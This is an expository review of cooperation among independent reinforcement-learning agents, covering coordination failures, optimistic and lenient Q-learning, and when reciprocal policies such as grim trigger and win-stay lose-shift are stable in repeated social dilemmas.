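# How cooperation emerges among independent learning agents, and what human guidance adds

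## Independent learners, the games they play and what counts as cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agents may be characters in a video game, robots in a warehouse or cars on a road. Designers rarely specify how the agents should treat one another, so whether they work together depends on the rewards, on the learning rule and partly on chance. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into team games, where all agents receive a common reward, and mixed-motive games, where each agent has its own reward.

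### Learning with one agent

At each step a single agent observes the state of its environment, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. It receives a reward, *r*, and the environment moves to a new state, *s′*. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

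The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of the same reward now. γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move, as Littman explains in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Littman's test matches of a small soccer game worked this way, with a one-in-ten chance at every step of ending in a draw.

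Q-learning is the simplest widely used method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.5) = 2.35.

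An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. Agents therefore usually pick a random action with a small probability ε and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. Some early multi-agent experiments instead used Boltzmann exploration, in which actions with higher estimates are more likely and a "temperature" parameter controls how random the choice is. For one agent in a finite, unchanging environment, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

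Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, raising the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. Many of the more recent experiments on cooperation use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of this kind.

### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends this model to *N* agents. All agents choose an action at the same time, and the joint action determines both the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted return, often while seeing only part of the state, such as the area of the map around it. A Markov game with one agent is the ordinary single-agent problem, and one with a single state is the kind of payoff table used in game theory. Littman brought the model into machine learning in 1994 but treated only two players with opposite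 interests, and he acknowledged that this restriction rules out cooperation as a topic.

An independent learner is an agent that updates its behaviour from its own observations and rewards and treats its co-players as part of the environment. Tan, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran Q-learning this way in 1993, with hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. The independent hunters served as the benchmark for hunters that shared what they saw, their past episodes or their learned policies. Where one hunter could catch the prey alone, sharing episodes or policies made learning faster but did not change the level the hunters finally reached. Where two hunters had to close in together, those that sensed their partner started slowly and then reached a level that independent hunters could not. (Tan's "cooperative" agents are agents that exchange information or sense one another,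 which is a different matter from agents that help one another.)

Five years later, *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the name "independent learners" and contrasted them with joint-action learners, which observe what the other agents do and estimate a value for every combination of actions. With two agents and two actions each, an independent learner estimates two values and a joint-action learner estimates four. With five agents and eight actions each, an independent learner estimates eight values and a joint-action learner estimates 32,768.

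At the other extreme, a central controller can gather everyone's observations and choose everyone's actions, which turns the group into one large agent. A popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a shared network estimates returns using all agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Du and colleagues point out that a central controller is rarely available outside simulators. It also requires someone with the right to train all the agents together, which is much more likely for one firm's warehouse robots than for cars from competing manufacturers.

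Independent learning takes little compute, scales easily and can work well. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) cites good results for it in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of team battles in a strategy game, but notes that it does not address credit assignment or non-stationarity. Credit assignment means working out which agent's action earned a shared reward. Non-stationarity means that the environment seems to change from one agent's viewpoint because the other agents are learning. The resulting policies can also be fragile. In Littman's soccer matches, a policy from two Q-learners trained against each other won 76% of its games against a hand-written opponent but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

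### Three games

Small payoff tables isolate the reasons independent learners do or do not cooperate. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

In the pure coordination game, which Claus and Boutilier used for their first comparison, the agents only have to match.

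| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks a side at random with equal probability and earns 5 on average. This is a shared-reward game because both agents always receive the same amount.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats as a prototype of the social contract. A group can catch a deer only if every hunter stays at his post, but a hunter who sees a hare pass can leave and catch it alone. The payoffs here are those Skyrms used in a 2007 Tanner Lecture.

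| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares separately. There is again a random equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag half the time and gets an average payoff no higher than from hunting hares.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
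|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium because defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if its co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its co-player defects. Yet both agents would be better off if they both cooperated, earning 3 each instead of 1.

An independent learner estimates the reward for each action from its own experience, without modelling its co-player. Rewards vary from round to round, but its estimates drift towards the averages. These depend on the tables and on *p*, the share of rounds in which the co-player goes left, hunts the stag or cooperates. In the coordination game, left earns 10*p* on average and right earns 10(1 − *p*), so the better choice is whichever side the co-player already favours. In the stag hunt, the stag earns 1 + 2*p* and the hare always earns 2, so the stag is worth hunting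 once the co-player hunts it more than half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is always better, and its lead of 1 + *p* grows as the co-player cooperates more.

This arithmetic leads to two different failures. The first occurs in the coordination game and the stag hunt, where the agents can miss an outcome that is best for both of them, and that neither would want to leave, because they lack a way to arrive there together. Claus and Boutilier found that two independent learners with Boltzmann exploration settled the simple matching game fairly quickly, reaching each of the two matching outcomes in about half of 100 trials. But when the agents explored uniformly at random, without using what they had learned, both actions had an average payoff of 5, so the agents had no reason to prefer either.

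In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, agents can know which joint outcome is best and still move away from it, because each gains by defecting. Better communication or a clearer plan does not remove that gain. A different reward can change the result, as can repeated encounters in which agents reciprocate, making their own cooperation depend on how others have behaved.

Du and colleagues use football to show how interests can shift from common to conflicting. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. If each player also earns a bonus per goal, they may not always pass, although personal and team interests still mostly agree. If the rival manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, players can gain personally by harming their team.

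The term "social dilemma" can blur this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the standard letters for the payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The definition that Du and colleagues report requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, plus at least one of two motives to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has both motives. The stag hunt has only fear but still meets the definition. It doesn't meet a narrower one, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The narrower definition is better for explaining why learners fail, since a stag hunter who trusts the others has no reason to chase the hare.

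### Measuring cooperation

In a payoff table, the obvious measure of cooperation is the share of cooperative acts. Larger environments, such as sequential social dilemmas (social dilemmas played out over many steps), have no single cooperative action. Cooperation there is a pattern of behaviour, so researchers have to decide what to count. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such environments, has a separate count for each game, such as the number of river tiles cleaned where pollution stops apples from growing, or the number of apples left unharvested where overharvesting prevents regrowth.

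*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a more general definition. A joint policy is cooperative if it maximises the summed discounted return of both agents, and one agent's policy is cooperative if it is part of some such joint policy. This works for the prisoner's dilemma above, where mutual cooperation yields 6 in total and no other outcome yields more than 5. It works less well for the coordination game. Left and right each belong to a best joint policy, so an agent going left and an agent going right both count as cooperative even though they earn nothing. The definition also depends on the condition 2R > T + S. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the largest total comes from one agent exploiting the other.

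Most experiments therefore report several group-level measures side by side. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced a set that is still in use. Collective return, which they call efficiency, adds up the rewards of all agents and divides by the length of the episode. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards, so it falls when they strip a resource early. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

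E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent *i*. E is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one of *N* agents takes everything. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows why none of these measures is enough on its own.

| Outcome | Share of cooperative acts | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| One defects | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
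| Both defect | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Exploitation achieves five sixths of the best possible total while one agent gets nothing. Mutual defection is perfectly equal.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Perolat and colleagues placed independent Q-learners in an apple orchard where apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and never regrow in a patch that agents have picked bare. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. At the start of training the agents wandered at random, and their collective return was already close to its peak because they were poor at harvesting. As they improved, they emptied the orchard, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Later both collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting level, because the agents had learned to shoot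 one another rather than to show restraint, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment.

A fourth measure revealed this. Peace, the average number of agents not sitting out a penalty, fell while the other measures rose. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still reports all four, and computes them from the environment's original rewards rather than the modified ones. This is a sensible precaution in any study that alters rewards, because otherwise the measures would change along with the agents.

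Even when some agents contribute to the common good, the group's total harvest doesn't show which ones. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. The most productive group, whose agents were also rewarded for the others' average earnings, collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Another group collected about 12% fewer apples, but its agents split both the cleaning and the apples about equally.

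Measures that capture this difference include the return of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare. Nash welfare is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it drops sharply when any agent is left with nothing. It was 70 for the most productive group and 270 for the group that shared the work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures how much labour the group puts into the common good and how evenly the agents divide that labour.

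Shared-reward games are easier to score, because the common reward or the win rate works for everyone. But these scores do not show whether teammates blocked each other or duplicated work, so *Coordination Matters* (2026) adds measures of interference, joint task completion, division of labour and wasted effort. For mixed-motive games, Du and colleagues found little agreement on measures other than collective return. Most of the others were specific to one task or one method. The choice of measure can determine which method looks best. When Mohamed and colleagues compared Clean Up configurations, the best by collective return was a learner with access to the other agents' rewards, while the best by Nash welfare had to estimate those rewards from its own experience.

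## Why learners with the same goal still fail to coordinate

When all agents receive the same reward, none can gain by defecting. Independent learners still often miss the best outcome, even in games with two agents and three actions each. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) traces these failures to several causes, which often occur together, and tests which learning rules can cope with them.

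### Co-players that keep changing

Q-learning loses its single-agent convergence guarantee because of non-stationarity. Suppose an agent's co-player in the coordination game goes left 80% of the time, and the agent's estimate for left settles near 8. If the co-player then starts going right 80% of the time, left is worth only 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent has to try left about seven more times to correct half the error, and the co-player may change again in the meantime.

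Independent learners can converge despite non-stationarity. Claus and Boutilier proved that in repeated games with a single payoff table and a shared reward, they almost surely reach an equilibrium. The proof requires each agent to keep trying all its actions, lower its learning rate slowly enough and gradually stop exploring. But nothing ensures that the equilibrium is the best one. Reaching it can also take very long, because agents discover improvements more slowly as they explore less.

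### Several equally good solutions

Where two outcomes are equally good, the agents have to settle on the same one. They soon do in the coordination game, but this is harder in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. Both agents earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, but they are penalized if one chooses the first and the other the third. The second action is safe because it earns 2 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. If the penalty is 100 and the other agent chooses at random, the first and third actions average −30 and the second averages about 0.7. Agents that explore at random early on therefore tend to settle on the second action and earn 2 instead of 10.

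Even without a large penalty, the choice can stay open for a long time. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, followed two learners in the penalty game whose estimates for the first and third actions both stayed near 10 for about 6,500 rounds. Then one agent happened to settle on the first action, and its co-player followed about 250 rounds later. A simple rule can speed this up: keep the first good action found until another one looks strictly better. The rule is itself a convention, so it works only if all agents follow it. (Agents can also pick up conventions from recorded human play.)

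### Noise from exploration

If each of *n* agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. An agent that receives a poor reward cannot tell whether its own action was bad, a co-player has changed its policy, or a co-player was exploring. If it reacts too quickly to a co-player's exploration, its co-players have to adapt to the reaction, and the agents can abandon a good joint policy. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, both agents had correctly ranked the best action first after about 2,000 rounds, then abandoned it about 500 rounds later.

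Reducing exploration over time helps, but the schedule is hard to get right. Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learners on the penalty game with a penalty of 100. The exploration temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor every round. With a factor of 0.997, 97% of trials ended at one of the best outcomes. With 0.998, 73% did, with 0.99, 62% did, and with 0.9, none did.

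### Unclear credit for a joint result

When agents share a reward, they also can't tell from it whose actions earned it. If one robot delivers a parcel while another stands still, both receive the same reward, and the idle robot raises its estimate of the value of standing still. Du and colleagues connect this to the "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents leave the work to others.

Many remedies rely on centralised training. Value decomposition networks learn a separate value for each agent and train the sum of these values to match the team's return. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) measure an agent's contribution as the difference between the estimated return of the actual joint action and the average return if that agent had drawn its action again while the others kept theirs. Computing this difference requires a network that takes every agent's action as input during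 training, which independent learners do not have.

### The climbing game

In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, learners can miss the best outcome. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell for their pair of actions.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, the co-player's choices are close to random, so the row agent's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, its second about −5.7, and its third about 1.7. The third action is also the best on average for the column agent, so both agents start by playing it and earn 5.

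The agents do not stay at (third, third), because it is not an equilibrium. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, one agent discovered that its second action earns 6 when the other plays its third. The other agent then switched to its own second action, which raised the reward to 7. They stopped there, because an agent that tries its first action alone now causes a loss of 30. If the column agent mixed only its first and second actions, it would have to pick the first more than 73% of the time before the row agent's best choice was also its first. In the stag hunt, that threshold was one half.

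Learners with the same goal can fail to coordinate because of relative overgeneralisation. An agent can prefer its part in a worse equilibrium to its part in the best one because it judges each action by its average result over whatever its co-players do. Wei and Luke point out that this requires at least three actions per agent, which may explain why researchers who tested their methods on very small games paid it little attention.

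### Optimistic learners

An agent could instead judge each action by its best result so far. In the climbing game, the row agent's actions would then score 11, 7 and 5, so it would choose the first. Distributed Q-learning works this way. The agent raises an estimate when it sees a better result and ignores worse ones, assuming that a co-player's mistake caused them. If each agent also keeps the first good action it finds, the method provably finds an optimal joint policy in any shared-reward Markov game without randomness.

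Optimistic learning fails when rewards are random. Suppose that when both agents choose their second action in the climbing game, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. An optimistic agent judges each action by the highest reward it has received, so it prefers the action that once gave 14 to the one that gives at most 11. But the agents still average only 7 when both choose the second action.

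Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. The agent first computes the target that ordinary Q-learning would use:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

It then updates its estimate at one of two speeds:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α y, if y ≥ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β y, if y < Q(s, a)

Here β is smaller than α, so bad news counts for less than good news. Take α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a current estimate of 5 for the first action in the climbing game. A payoff of −30 lowers the estimate to 4.65, whereas ordinary Q-learning would lower it to 1.5. A payoff of 11 raises it to 5.6 under both rules. Against a co-player choosing at random, the estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance:

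0.1 (11 − Q) = 0.01 (Q + 30) + 0.01 Q

The solution is about 6.7 for the first action, about 4.8 for the second and about 4.2 for the third, so the first action now ranks highest even while the co-player is still exploring.

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. In Wei and Luke's version, every action in every state has its own temperature *T*, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses the action (in games with several states, some heat also flows back from later states). The agent always accepts results that raise its estimate. It accepts a worse result with probability

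1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how lenient the agent is. With θ = 1, the agent accepts 2% of worse results at first, 39% after about 640 tries and 99% after about 1,100. It thus starts out close to a fully optimistic learner and ends up as an ordinary one that averages over noise.

Wei and Luke compared these rules on the climbing game and on two versions whose random payoffs had the same averages as the original. They tuned every method to each game and ran it 10,000 times. The table shows the share of runs that found the best joint action.

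| | Fixed payoffs | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 100% | 99% | 90% |

In shorter runs with other settings, Matignon and colleagues had found 82% and 0% for hysteretic learning in the two random versions, so the exact figures depend heavily on the set-up. Lenient learning's lead also depends on choosing θ to suit the noise, which requires some knowledge of the game. Wei and Luke set θ to ten million for fixed payoffs, one thousand for partly random ones and ten for fully random ones. In another of their games, where chance affected which state came next, lenient learners found the best policy in only 73% of runs. They also do badly when their initial estimates are too high, because they then ignore almost everything they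 experience until the temperature has dropped. Earlier experiments found that lenient learners easily reach the best equilibrium with one another but have difficulty doing so with agents that use a different learning rule.

Optimism has drawbacks in larger environments too. Matignon and colleagues trained two predators to catch a prey on a ten-by-ten grid where moves sometimes went astray. Both predators received a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 50 for a collision or an attack without support. By the end of training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and fully optimistic learners about 25. Ordinary Q-learners made the fewest captures but also incurred the fewest penalties, about 2,300 in the last 1,000 trials, compared with 3,300 for the hysteretic learners and 6,100 for the fully optimistic ones.

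The total number of agents matters less than the number that interact at once. In another test, 270 independent agents each controlled one small actuator on a surface and together had to move an object to a target. After 300 trials, agents using ordinary Q-learning got the object there in about 20 steps, compared with an ideal of about three. Their policies were unstable, but only 16 agents affected the object at a time, so the coordination problem was much smaller than one involving all 270.

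### Sharing experience

Agents can also learn from their co-players' experience. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht gave each agent its own policy but updated it with every agent's observations, actions and rewards. Because a co-player's data come from a different policy, the update weights each item by the probability that the learning agent would have chosen the action, divided by the probability with which the co-player chose it. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the experience gets a weight of 0.5.

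Christianos and colleagues tested experience sharing in tasks where rewards are rare. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, agents that shared experience made about 24 deliveries per episode, compared with 14 for independent learners and 10 for robots that all used one common policy. Sharing added less than 3% to computing time. They attribute the gain to agents improving at similar rates while still being free to develop different roles. Without sharing, one robot often learned first and took all the deliveries, which left the others little to learn from. In many of these tasks each agent had its own reward, so the results don't test shared-reward games alone. In one foraging task where the agents had to cooperate, sharing raised the fraction of food collected from 0.37 to 0.64.

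The method assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, and that what is good for one is roughly good for another. It also requires access to the co-players' data, which agents from different owners may not have. Agents using the method can still learn bad behavior. In a StarCraft battle with a reward only at the end, they learned to run away from the enemy rather than win. More data alone does not solve the climbing game either, because the first action still has a poor average payoff against co-players that explore.

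### Independent learning and centralised training

By 2020 many researchers expected centralised training to outperform independent learning on team tasks. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared independent PPO with two leading centralised methods, MAPPO and QMIX, on 16 battle maps in which each agent controls one unit. MAPPO is PPO with a network that estimates returns from the full state of the game. QMIX combines the agents' individual values into a team value that cannot fall when an individual value rises.

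Independent PPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps and two easy ones, and was competitive on a few more. On the difficult map "corridor", it won 80% of its battles, while MAPPO won none. On another map it won 60% to MAPPO's 9%, but on three others the gap between the two was ten points or less.

When PPO updates on a batch of experience, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Without clipping, performance was poor on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping counters some non-stationarity by suppressing disastrous updates. This is plausible, but they did not measure non-stationarity directly. Their agents were also not fully independent, because they shared one set of network weights and so learned from one another's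 experience.

Independent PPO has since become a common baseline, for instance in the cooking game Overcooked. Newer comparisons give a similarly mixed picture. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, both independent PPO and MAPPO did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO was ahead in three. Among Q-learning methods, however, QMIX beat independent learners in several scenarios, so the learning rule may matter as much as whether training is centralised. *Coordination Matters* found no approach that was best on every measure. MAPPO and a related centralised method often had some of the highest returns but did not always avoid conflicts or idle time. With a fully centralised controller, relatively few agents often interfered with one another's tasks.

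Centralised training does not automatically prevent relative overgeneralisation. QMIX's restriction prevents it from representing a game like the climbing game, where switching to the first action helps or hurts depending on what the co-player does. StarCraft battles may contain few such situations, because units can coordinate in a series of small steps instead of all at once. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO was also prone to relative overgeneralisation in a stag hunt with a penalty for failed coordination.

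## When self-interested learners defect and when they learn to reciprocate

A better learning rule can lead both agents to the best outcome in the climbing game, where neither then has a reason to leave it, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it only helps them discover that defecting gives a higher payoff. Self-interested learners need some other reason to cooperate, such as the prospect that defecting now will lower their payoffs later. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate when that prospect is enough to make them cooperate.

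### Defection in a single round

Geng and colleagues mostly study the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma with two parameters. Cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its co-player a larger benefit *b*. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever its co-player does and however often that co-player explores. Independent learners that try both actions often enough therefore end up defecting, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

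Q-learners can appear to cooperate even here. Suppose two Q-learners start with the same optimistic estimates and both rank cooperating first. They update the estimate for cooperating almost every round, but the estimate for defecting only when they explore. Exploratory defections usually earn 3, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Both agents then switch to defecting and earn nothing. The estimate for defecting falls quickly, while the outdated estimate for cooperating hardly changes, so the agents soon go back to cooperating.

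Geng and colleagues show that this cycle can sustain itself if ε < 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 in the example. At ε = 0.1, their formula implies that the agents rank cooperating first about 97% of the time. The calculation assumes that both agents have identical estimates and therefore switch together. Either agent would earn more by defecting, and would notice this if it explored more. A high rate of cooperation in an experiment with little exploration is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned to reciprocate.

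### Three ways to reciprocate

Repeating the game changes nothing if the agents cannot remember earlier rounds, because their actions then have no effect on how their co-players treat them later. Remembering one round is enough to create that effect. Each agent then has separate estimates for four situations, depending on who cooperated in the last round. The table shows what four policies prescribe in each situation.

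| | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action if that earned one of the two higher payoffs (3 or 2) and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones (0 or −1). If one of two Pavlov agents defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

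### Which policies are stable

To test whether learners would stay with a policy, Geng and colleagues assume that all agents follow it. They then calculate an agent's expected return from each action in every situation, assuming it goes back to the policy afterwards. The policy passes if the action it prescribes always has a strictly higher expected return than the alternatives, even in situations that agents reach only by mistake.

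A policy that passes this test is stable under Q-learning, meaning that the agents' estimates return to their previous values after a small disturbance. A small disturbance does not change which action ranks first, so the co-players keep behaving in the same way and each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which Q-learning can solve. If another action is strictly better in any situation, learners cannot settle on the policy. The same test works for actor-critic learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy directly but also estimates returns. The proof describes the average course of learning when learning rates are small, so chance can still drive agents away from a stable policy.

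When exploration is rare, the conditions follow from short calculations. Under grim trigger, an agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better if

γ > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor has to exceed 1/3.

Under win-stay lose-shift, an agent that defects earns *b*, then nothing for one round, and then the benefits of cooperation again. Had it cooperated, it would have earned b − c in both rounds. It should therefore cooperate if (1 + γ)(b − c) > b, or

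γ > c/(b − c)

The threshold in the example is 1/2. Win-stay lose-shift requires agents to be more patient than grim trigger does because its punishment is milder. If the benefit is no more than twice the cost, no discount factor below 1 is high enough for win-stay lose-shift to sustain cooperation.

Tit-for-tat fails the test at every discount factor. If the co-player plays tit-for-tat, cooperating costs *c* now and brings *b* in the next round, which is worth γb today. When γb is greater than *c*, the agent should cooperate in every situation, even where tit-for-tat would have it retaliate. When γb is smaller, it should always defect. A patient learner that faces tit-for-tat thus becomes an unconditional cooperator, which a co-player that is still learning can exploit. (Researchers who want agents to play tit-for-tat can teach it by demonstration, and agents that anticipate their co-players'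 learning can steer it towards cooperation or use it for extortion.)

In Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the same policies survive: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Their condition for win-stay lose-shift covers any prisoner's dilemma:

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

For the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the right-hand side is 1, so win-stay lose-shift is never stable. Grim trigger is still stable for γ above 1/2. Results from a prisoner's dilemma with one set of payoffs therefore may not hold for another.

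### Why grim trigger is fragile

An agent that explores will sometimes defect by accident. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to cooperate in the same round, whereas win-stay lose-shift recovers in two rounds. Exploration also changes the discount factors at which each policy is stable, as the formulas of Geng and colleagues show for b = 3 and c = 1.

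| | Exploration close to zero | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | above 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.995 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | above 0.50 | above 0.51 | above 0.65 |

Grim trigger now also has an upper limit on γ, because very patient agents no longer want to carry out the punishment. Suppose both agents are defecting, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.999. If one of them cooperates, it loses 1, but there is a 0.5% chance that its co-player cooperates by accident in the same round, which restarts cooperation. A restart is worth about 330, so this chance is worth about 1.6, more than the 1 the agent loses. The agent should therefore keep trying to cooperate, although grim trigger requires it to defect.

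Win-stay lose-shift has no upper limit on the discount factor, but it becomes unstable if agents explore too much. In the example, no discount factor makes it stable once the exploration rate ε exceeds about 0.23.

### How learners escape defection

Always defecting also passes the test, however patient the agents are. Two defectors might therefore never discover that reciprocity would be better for both.

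Geng and colleagues simulated learners with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, and gave them starting estimates that favoured defection in every situation. Over 100 runs, the agents typically moved from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger was not an option by the end because γ was above its upper limit, which is about 0.985 for these payoffs when ε is 0.01.

Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to chance. Their agents updated their estimates after each batch of interactions, 64 in this case. In a small batch, cooperation may do unusually well by luck, and the resulting update can be large enough to change the policy. A large batch averages out this luck, with noise falling by half when the batch is four times as large.

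In a one-shot stag hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, agents that started out defecting soon switched to cooperation if they learned from small batches, but kept defecting if the batches were large. When exploration is rare, the rate of switching falls roughly exponentially with batch size. If agents switch about once in 100 updates, doubling the batch would reduce this to about once in 10,000.

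Noise can also push agents from cooperation into defection. In the stag hunt, they spend more time cooperating than defecting if R + S > T + P, as in this test. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, small batches do not help agents escape defection in the same way, because the game has no stable cooperative outcome.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can also leave defection without lucky batches, if they start with suitable estimates. Their two agents use a single shared table of estimates, remember one round and begin by always defecting. Without exploration, learning has three stages:

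1. Both agents defect and earn little, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. Once it drops below a more optimistic estimate for cooperating, both agents cooperate.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until cooperating looks better there too.
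3. They now cooperate after both matching outcomes, which is win-stay lose-shift, and what they earn from it gives them no reason to change.

For the agents to reach win-stay lose-shift, their starting estimates have to lie in particular ranges. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, the estimate for cooperating must start between 0 and about 1.9 after mutual defection, and between about 1.9 and 5 after mutual cooperation. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any of their conditions, the agents did not reach win-stay lose-shift.

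With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the agents are still very likely to switch from defection to a more cooperative policy. In runs of 2,000 rounds, lower exploration and learning rates made this switch more likely, and no run led to cooperation at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2. A neural network trained first against a random opponent and then against itself also learned win-stay lose-shift, after about 6,000 iterations.

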